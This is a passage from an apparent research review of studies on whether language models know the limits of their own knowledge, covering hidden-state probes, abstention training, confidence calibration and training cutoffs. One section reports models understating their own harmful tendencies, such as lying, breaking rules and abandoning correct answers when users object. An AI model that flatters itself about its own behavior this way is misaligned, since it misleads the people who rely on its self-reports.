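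Training a model to abstain ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of Llama to abstain on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers on 1,000 others. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of the unassociated cases, 28% of the associated ones and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. A second version, trained on associated hallucinations instead, abstained on only 33% of new associated cases. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the scattered hidden states of associated errors, which have no common pattern for the model to learn. The training was also light (one pass over 2,000 examples, with small adapters added to the weights), so a developer might be able to do better than 33%.

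### A correlation planted in the training data

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the labeling problem by controlling the association themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined the linked attribute with probability ρ, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise they picked the attribute at random. They then trained small models on descriptions of half the people.

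When ρ was zero, some hallucination detectors worked well. As ρ rose toward 0.9, linear probes on hidden states and methods based on output probabilities both performed much worse. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unseen people also became less effective, and models with a billion weights did no better than those with 100 million. The result held when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model.

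This strongly supports the claim that a learned association can make a detector fail, because only the strength of the association changed. But when ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname is right at least nine times in ten, even for a person the model has never encountered. Many of those questions would fall inside the model's knowledge boundary on a behavioral measure, so abstaining would be more cautious but not obviously better.

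For existing models, Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either. If the question's entities appear in 40 articles, the answer's in 30 and both in 20, the overlap is 20/50, or 0.4. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, detectors for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B did worse as overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap of the five. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 became more confident and more consistent as overlap rose. This is evidence that the problem extends to much larger models, though overlap is only a stand-in for what the models learned.

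### Could anything inside the model mark an associated error?

Whether an internal signal can reveal a model's mistake depends on whether the model also has the right answer. If its weights link Obama's birth to Chicago and contain nothing about Honolulu, no internal signal could reveal the mistake. It would be unreasonable to require one, since a sincerely misinformed person has no inner sign of being wrong either. But if the model answers "Honolulu" when the question is worded differently, its weights contain information that conflicts with "Chicago", and a detector might find it. The labels in Cheang and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases.

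*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) examined errors of the second sort. *HACK* selected cases in which a model had the correct answer but gave a wrong one to a naturally worded prompt, with high certainty. These cases formed a consistent group rather than random noise. An answer can therefore be false even when the model has the relevant fact and is confident in its answer.

A probe of a model's internal states may not need to depend on recall about the subject. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the answer in 12 open models, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. Some predictions flipped, while others barely changed. The second group also stayed nearly the same when the model read only its own answer, without the question, so some evidence about truth comes from the answer alone. Separate probes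 for the two groups and related methods raised detection scores by up to 10%.

This helps least with popular subjects, where associated hallucinations are more common, because Luo and colleagues found that predictions relied on the answer alone mainly for rare subjects. They also found that the models were more accurate when the predictions depended on the question, but part of that link may come from grouping cases by whether blocking the question flipped the prediction. If blocking the question makes any answer look like a guess, only predictions of "correct" can flip, so the question-dependent group would contain only answers predicted to be correct.

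Another reply is that researchers should measure something other than a fixed hidden state. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) accepts that these states don't reveal errors a model repeats with confidence, and proposes measuring gradient sensitivity, or how strongly the model reacts to small disturbances. Some evidence also supports treating different errors separately. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers to questions that invite common misconceptions involve different internal patterns from wrong answers to plain factual questions. These two groups only partly resemble associated and unassociated hallucinations.

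Even if we accept the findings of Cheang and colleagues, a signal of recall would still catch most errors in their data, because most were unassociated. It would usefully warn a developer when the model has little to draw on, as long as nobody treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the answer is true.

### What the question alone gives away

A probe can also succeed by learning which questions are hard, as the small text encoder did when it predicted Llama's errors from the questions alone. Suppose a model is weak on history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that has learned only that the model fails on history will flag the model's correct answers about Lincoln as errors. Seo and colleagues call such clues question-side shortcuts. To estimate what the model's own state contributes, they subtract the encoder's score, which they call the "approximate question-side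 effect", from the probe's score. This assumes the two contributions add up. If they overlap, for instance because a model has stored few facts about a difficult subject, the method attributes all of the overlap to the question.

The table shows that shortcuts also exist in three question sets besides ParaRel, again with Llama 3 8B. Mintaka contains varied trivia, HotpotQA contains questions that combine several facts, and Explain contains requests to describe a named subject. The controls either removed question types that are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions, or used different subject areas for training and testing.

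| Questions | Text encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, both controls | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, question type controlled | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Explain, original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The probe scored lower in every controlled version, so shortcuts had inflated the original results. Its lead over the encoder survived for short answers and grew on HotpotQA, but halved for the longer answers in Explain. Seo and colleagues conclude that hidden-state detectors generalize poorly in long answers. Hidden states can also seem less valuable when compared with a model's outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) found in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that adding hidden states to a strong output-based predictor raised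 AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

Some tests of self-knowledge can be passed using only information in the question. SelfAware, a widely used dataset, asks models to recognize unanswerable questions such as "What is a happy life?" Seo and colleagues point out that each question's label is the same for a small model, a large model or a person. Labeling the questions correctly therefore requires reading comprehension and doesn't show what a particular model has stored.

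### Questions that one model can answer and another can't

A text encoder is a weak comparison because it has little knowledge of its own, so *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) used a stronger model. After fine-tuning on questions and answers from a broad academic test, Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama itself did. Llama should have had the advantage if it had useful private information about its own correctness. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found something similar when it asked models which of two names they recognized better. Their rankings correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of models knew each name, and were unrelated to their own performance on the names they knew.

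Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide private information. They trained probes to predict whether each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, another model's states usually worked about as well. But pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicts Gemma's success will mostly predict Llama's too.

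Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes and scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Both models' hidden states contain information about the topic and the fame of the subject, so an advantage for a model's own states should come from something else. The model's own states did better in all nine factual comparisons but showed no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was small. When they added a 32-billion-weight model as a further comparison, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, and 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer. It was near zero in early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which fits a signal that depends on recall.

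The selection of questions exaggerates the lead somewhat, because on these questions any signal in the other model's hidden states that predicts its own success favors the wrong prediction. But this could happen only if those states contained something specific to the model that produced them, so the result is still good evidence that probes detect more than difficulty. It doesn't show whether they detect recall or truth, because a question that only Llama can answer is usually one where only Llama has something to recall.

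### Five readings of the signal

Researchers have offered at least five accounts of what an internal signal might register:

- Familiarity: the model has a well-developed representation of the name.
- Frequency: the name appeared often in the training text.
- Difficulty: questions on this topic are hard for models in general.
- Recall: the model is retrieving something it associates with the subject.
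- Truth: the answer is correct.

These usually go together. The table lists a comparison that pulls each pair apart and the reading that the result favors.

| Readings | Comparison | Result favors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity or frequency | Names with different page views, before and after extra training in Polish (Brzezinka) | Varies by model |
| Familiarity or difficulty | Famous and obscure athletes, same question (*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*) | Familiarity |
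| Familiarity or recall | Swapping one familiarity feature, or the whole hidden state, between a common name and an alias (Che and Li) | Separate signals |
| Familiarity or truth | Right and wrong answers about famous athletes (*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*) | Familiarity |
| Frequency or difficulty | Same questions, two models trained on different text (Kadavath and colleagues) | Mostly difficulty |
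| Frequency or recall | Right and wrong answers, allowing for page views (Brzezinka) | More than frequency |
| Frequency or truth | Page views and probes on associated errors (Cheang and colleagues) | Neither strongly |
| Difficulty or recall | Questions on which two models disagree (Ashuach and colleagues) | Some recall |
| Difficulty or truth | Two answers to one question (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*) | Slightly more than difficulty |
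| Recall or truth | Associated errors and correct answers (Cheang and colleagues) | Recall |

To compare familiarity with frequency, Brzezinka correlated models' familiarity scores with Polish Wikipedia page views for 1,200 real Polish people and places. The rank correlation was 0.57 for Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, but only 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 for Qwen3-14B, although both of those models separated real names from invented ones. Further training on Polish text raised a Llama model's correlation from 0.19 to 0.36. The page views had not changed, so the score must depend on what each model has learned.

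The score also predicted wrong answers in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka controlled for page views and subject area. It may still have tracked only familiarity, because page views measure a model's exposure imperfectly. Across 22 models, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that a model gives to a name.

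The Bielik models provide clearer evidence that a signal can track familiarity without reliably tracking correctness. The spread of activity in these models separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Among the 42 famous athletes, however, neither this measure nor a probe reliably separated those about whom a model answered correctly from the rest. The probe's AUROC was 0.93 in the largest model, which failed to answer correctly about only nine athletes, but 0.58 in the smallest, where the two groups were nearly equal in size. With so few names and a free choice of layer, a high score can easily arise by chance.

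Difficulty accounts for much of the remaining signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* included the hidden state at the end of the prompt in its estimate of difficulty. Beyond that estimate, the states from later in the reasoning added only 0.056 AUROC, with a range that includes zero.

Truth has fared worst as a general interpretation of these signals, partly because truth probes respond to surface form. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a test by Levinstein and Herrmann in which negating the sentences reduced Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier to chance. The classifier may have learned something like "true and contains no negation". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that several kinds of truth probe performed worse after superficial changes in wording, even for models that usually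 answered correctly.

Separating familiarity from recall requires facts about the same subject that a model knows unequally well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) explains why such cases are common. Texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times, and every mention reinforces its name, but few of those mentions give the year it opened. For obscure entities, models recognized names only slightly more often than founding years (30% against 26%), but this gap, which a familiarity signal would miss, widened as entities became better known.

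A model can be less accurate about more famous entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall of facts rose from 34% to 47%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both figures rose. A detector that treated fame as a sign of reliability would therefore help with DeepSeek V3.2 but mislead with GPT-5.4.

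## Do models use and report what their hidden states contain?

A signal in the hidden states helps users only if it affects what the model writes. Orgad and colleagues found that a model's hidden states can favor the correct answer even when the model generates a wrong one. If this is common, a knowledge boundary drawn from a model's answers is too narrow.

### Correct answers that a model never generates

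Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. They take some correct answers to a question and some plausible wrong ones, score them all by one method, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

An external scoring method uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

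One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Pairs in the right order | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | BMW |
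| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | BMW |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 8 of 8 | Volvo Buses |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K than any external method for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it.

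The comparison favors the probe somewhat, because it learned from labeled questions of the same four kinds and the external methods had no such training. K also measures only the order of the scores. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, so a developer who required at least 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, including the correct ones.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly. On average, the most common answer was correct 22.0% of the time, and the answer with the highest probe score was correct 23.7% of the time. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's choice would have been correct 32.0% of the time.

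*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe read the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. When it had to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, well below its scores across different questions and no better than counting how often each answer came up. Most of its success came from detecting which questions the model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on right and wrong answers to the same question, which may have helped it rank them. Still, the evidence that hidden states show whether a model can answer a question is stronger than the evidence that they show which answer is right.

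### A correct verdict behind a misplaced threshold

When a probe succeeds where a model's answers fail, the model's output scores may still contain the missing information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

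A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures absent from its training data. The model's logit margin between YES and NO reached 0.89 without training a probe. This margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer would change to NO. For example, if two valid conclusions had margins of 6 and 5 and two invalid ones had margins of 4 and 1, the model would answer YES to all four, although a threshold of 4.5 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones.

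Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. With a threshold of about 2.9 instead of zero, accuracy rose to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, because it moved the average margin close to zero and mostly preserved the order of the margins. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93).

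They use the two AUROCs to distinguish three ways in which a model's answers can be uninformative.

| Diagnosis | Probe | Logit margin | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | None, since there is nothing to recover |

The 0.6B model's failure was mostly miscalibration. A small part was concealed, as measured by the probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin. In the 8B model, the probe led by only 0.008 (0.989 against 0.980). The 8B model's written answers were only 85% accurate, largely because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin raised accuracy to 94%.

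In a second task, the 0.6B model had to work out where an ant would be after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54, both close to chance. For paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.70 and 0.59. This lead is larger than any on the logic task, so the probe's advantage is not always negligible.

In both tasks, unlike in factual recall, the prompt contains everything the model needs to find the answer. The logic result also overstates how well the model checks an argument. A probe still scored 0.82 without the premises in the prompt, because many of the edited conclusions were implausible on their own.

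A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a threshold doesn't change. Their closest equivalent to the logit margin was the probability of "True", and the probe beat it for every model. Factual recall may therefore involve more concealed information than logic does, although the probe's extra training could account for some of the difference. A misplaced threshold seems more relevant when a model is asked directly whether it knows something. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player, the margin favored "Yes" even for unknown players. If the margin was still lower for unknown players than for known ones, moving the threshold would correct some of those answers.

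Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most probing studies work. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as hidden states when keyword matching supplied the labels (0.87 against 0.86). When two strong language models judged correctness instead, the visible features predicted it better than the probes did on the 4B model, by 12 to 13 points, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments. We shouldn't expect the same result for short factual answers, where a wrong name can look like a right one. But a study that claims to find hidden knowledge in generated text should first rule out that its probe is only picking up visible features like these.

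### Specific answers about invented people

A model can also have a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still complete a sentence about it with a specific detail. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) studied this in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers are as informative as they can be without asserting things they don't know. Someone who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can say "Australia" or "his home country". A model could likewise give a vaguer answer instead of inventing a town.

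Pythia suits this question because its developers trained it only on the Pile, a public, searchable collection of text. Srinivas and colleagues took real subjects from eight kinds of fact and had another model, Gemma 4 31B, invent similar names. In the samples they checked, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the kind of fact, while the median invented name appeared at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion weights, a linear probe at the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90. Another probe, just before the answer, could predict whether the model would complete the sentence with something specific or generic.

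Yet the two models whose completions they examined, with 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights, overwhelmingly gave specific completions for both real and invented names. In another test, larger models gave more probability to a wrong specific answer than to correct generic ones such as "his hometown". The smallest models gave more probability to the generic answers, perhaps because they had learned few rare place names.

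Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information needed for a vaguer answer but no policy that acts on it. This is fair, but it isn't surprising for base models, which give a stranger's birthplace for the same reason they give a stranger's birthday. That information could still affect how widely the models spread probability over possible towns.

The experiment also compares real names with invented ones rather than known facts with unknown ones. Suppose a model can answer 30 of 100 questions about real people and none of 100 questions about invented people. A perfect detector of invented names would mark all 100 questions about real people as answerable and be wrong about 70 of them. Its AUROC for predicting correct answers would be 0.79 over all 200 questions but 0.5 among the real people. The smallest Bielik model came close to this. The Pythia probes may also have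 learned something about the style of names that Gemma invents. The probes are good evidence that the Pythia models register whether a name occurred in training, but weak evidence about which facts those models can recall.

### How much confidence affects abstention

Chat models do use some internal information about confidence when they can abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple choice questions with four options each. They first required GPT-4o to choose one of the four. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

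The probability GPT-4o had given to its first choice predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. The model abstained half the time when this probability, after calibration, was about 77%, and more often when it was lower.

Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The pushes were at most 6% of the typical length of the hidden state, far smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues, so the result avoids a major weakness of the earlier steering experiments. However, Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the best answer and the fifth option, which was to abstain, so their direction may partly encode a preference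 for that option rather than confidence in an answer.

Models that use their confidence may still use it poorly. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, but only 69.1% of its remaining answers were right. It gave up about 34 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so it should have been able to choose much better which questions to answer. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest scores would give an accuracy of about 94%. Steering Gemma produced a similar trade-off. Compared with the strongest push toward high confidence, the strongest push toward low confidence avoided about 29 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about 30 correct ones.

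The prompt also mattered a great deal. Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions when no level was stated, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

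### What models say about their own knowledge

Users of chat models usually can't see hidden states or output scores, but they can ask how confident the model is. The replies tend to be unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Probes on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

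Xi and colleagues compared the calibration error of stated confidence with that of a probe in their two reasoning models. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and 60 are correct, that group contributes a difference of 0.30. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B answered under 7% of questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an error of 0.66, against 0.075 for a probe trained only on trivia. Over four question sets and both models, the error of stated confidence was 5 to 38 times as large as the probe's. A constant guess equal to the overall accuracy would also have a low calibration error, but the probe also had the higher AUROC in every comparison.

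A model's stated confidence may reflect how committed it is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for output probabilities. But it was worse than those probabilities at identifying correct answers.

Models also describe their general tendencies poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models from six developers to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and others covered bias, lying and breaking rules. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the measured rates.

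| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models gave no more accurate answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, but they predicted less harmful behavior for themselves. The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

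These results bear only partly on factual knowledge. The closest evaluation measured performance across the subjects of a broad academic exam. When models had seen the test items, their predictions correlated with their results at 0.43. When they were asked about AI agents in general instead, the correlation was 0.40. Self-knowledge could add little to these predictions, because the same subjects are mostly hard for all models and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model.

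Blandfort and Pawar also distinguish a tendency from a property of a single prompt. How often a model gives in to users is a rate over many conversations, and they argue that no single run represents it. Whether the model can recall one person's birthplace depends on what happens when it processes that question, and Ashuach and colleagues found that hidden states contain a little model-specific information about this. We should therefore distrust a model's claim to be reliable on chemistry, but Blandfort and Pawar's reasons apply less to a statement that it doesn't know where a particular person was born.

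Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Xi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of many trivia questions from Qwen3-14B and scored them with the probe. They replaced each answer's stated confidence with the probe's score, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on a selection of the edited answers. On question sets not used in training, the error of stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.11. It fell to 0.10 when they used the average score for each question instead of a separate score for each answer.

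In one example, the model was asked which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with a confidence of 85, which the edit lowered to 66. The correct answer is Glasgow, so 66 was better but still too high. The method can teach a model to report what the probe finds in its hidden states, including the probe's mistakes.

The probe's scores were better training targets than the actual share of sampled answers that were correct. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report information its hidden states already encode, but can only memorize the rest.

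### What fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does

Fine-tuning also affects what a model does when it has nothing to recall. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" from training questions it has no information about. It can't easily connect these questions to stored facts, but it can reduce its training error by learning what their answers usually look like. It should then give answers of that kind to new unfamiliar questions.

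To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

They then trained a model on trivia questions, changing the target answer for the unfamiliar ones to "I don't know". The model abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers at random, abstention no longer depended on familiarity, so the number of abstentions in the training data can't explain the effect. The model must have had some way to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and the training connected that to answering "I don't know". Cheang and colleagues found that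 such training works less well for wrong answers that come from a strong association.

Rewards have a similar influence. In another experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. If abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was worthwhile whenever the model had any chance of being right. If abstaining lost nothing, guessing was worthwhile only when that chance was above 60%. As the questions became less familiar, models trained under the first rule guessed more often and those trained under the second abstained more often.

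Training a model to give correct answers to unfamiliar questions can also damage its recall of facts it already had. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three base models on seven sets of questions, with the share of facts unknown to the model ranging from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on other questions fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and fell further with longer training. The models had not been trained to abstain, so they usually gave fluent wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

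Dimakopoulos and colleagues then looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased, and steered the model with one feature at a time. The table gives accuracy on the questions they used to choose the features.

| Model | Trained only on known facts | Trained only on unknown facts | Same, steered with the best feature |
|---|---|---|---|
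| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

A single feature recovered between 21% and 39% of the lost accuracy, and most of the improvement carried over to new questions. Steering can't add a missing fact, so at least some of the facts were probably still in the weights. The model trained only on known facts could also recall between 72% and 87% of the facts that the leading features recovered. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that part of the accuracy loss came from losing access to stored facts. A behavioral test before steering would have placed the recovered facts outside the model's knowledge boundary.

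However, many of the recovered facts concerned countries and capitals, and two of the most effective features in Llama respond to places in ordinary text. Steering may have worked partly by making the model more likely to name a country when the question called for one, and a country is easier to guess than a person's name. The best settings also pushed the features well past their levels in the model trained only on known facts, so steering did more than reverse the change caused by fine-tuning.

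## Is there one boundary or many?

Most of the evidence so far comes from short English questions about named people, places and works. A signal that works for those may not work for everything else a model could know. Suppose a model's training data end in 2024, and Nadia Orvell, an invented soil chemist, moved to a new university in 2025. A tester asks the model four questions about her, each ten times in English and ten times in Swahili.

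| Question | Correct in English | Correct in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| What is her field? | 9 | 3 |
| Where was she born? | 1 | 0 |
| Where did she work in 2023? | 8 | 2 |
| Where does she work now? | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only two of the eight questions fall inside the knowledge boundary. A signal that marked her name as known would be wrong about the other six. Adding a signal for the language of the question would leave two errors, on the English questions about her birthplace and her current employer. A signal for events after the training cutoff would correct the error about her employer, but only a signal for the particular fact would correct the one about her birthplace. If the tester asked the model to balance an equation from one of her papers, its success would depend on a skill that none of these signals measures.

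### Whole entities and single facts

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found work across kinds of entity, but like Gottesman and Geva's probe, they respond to the name, so they can't distinguish between knowing Orvell's field and knowing her birthplace. Haiku's false answer about Karpathy is an error of this kind, in which the model recognizes the name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for.

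A signal for a particular fact has to come later, once the model has processed both the name and the property being asked about. The correctness probes at the end of the question use such a position, as did the search that found Ferrando and colleagues' uncertainty feature. None of this work tested many facts about the same entities while holding the name's familiarity constant, so the evidence for a separate signal for individual facts is still indirect.

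### Languages

*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe trained in one language works in another. The study used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion weights and three kinds of material: questions with true or false premises, questions about real or invented entities, and true or false statements. For the first kind, annotators corrected false premises, for example by replacing Google with OpenAI in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The set covered eight languages, including Khmer and Lao, for which models have relatively little training text.

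For each language and layer, one study trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the question's last token and tested it on all the other languages. The probes transferred best in the middle and upper-middle layers. Even in the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, though, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer performed more evenly across languages.

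Much of the gap came from a simple displacement. If μ_English and μ_Khmer are the average hidden states for the same questions in the two languages, then

x_shifted = x + (μ_English − μ_Khmer)

moves a Khmer hidden state x into the region where the English probe learned its threshold. Suppose false premises score 2 points higher than true ones in both languages, but every Khmer question scores 5 points lower than its English version. The English threshold would then put all the Khmer questions on the same side, although the difference between true and false premises is intact. This shift greatly improved transfer. A more flexible linear map, which Xiao and colleagues fitted to translated pairs of questions, nearly closed the gap.

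This is good evidence for a signal shared across languages, but that signal doesn't show what the model knows in each language. Each question had the same label in every language, because a claim such as "Google released ChatGPT" is false in Khmer as well as in English. Xiao and colleagues did not check which facts a model could recall in English but not in Khmer, and they did not test Swahili, so their results don't settle the Orvell case.

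The models' answers did differ greatly by language. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B handled 31% of false-premise questions correctly in English, 8% in Khmer and under 1% in Lao. A hint that the premise might be false raised these figures to 42%, 12% and 2%. Xiao and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models don't fully use the information in their hidden states. They may be right, but the hint also told the model what to look for.

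### The training cutoff

Developers usually give a single end date for a model's training data. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured where models' knowledge actually stops, using multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated American facts such as monthly inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For this measurement, they dropped numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, which left a chance accuracy of about 27%.

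Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on values from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023, and it kept claiming to know values up to early 2023. GPT-5 erred in the other direction, answering 76% of the controlled questions correctly but claiming to know only 38% of the values in the full set. Among the values it said it didn't know, it got 75% right within the period its knowledge covered and 33% afterwards. Some of those disclaimers may have been reasonable, because a model can recognize a number among four options without being able to produce it unaided.

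It was also easy to change where the model said its knowledge ended. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if today were a specified past date, the rate at which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed.

Llama's knowledge of monthly economic figures ends in mid-2021, but its knowledge of other subjects may extend later. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of when models' knowledge of dated events ends, found several partial cutoffs within single models, which it attributes to different phases of training. The time boundary is therefore a set of boundaries that vary by subject.

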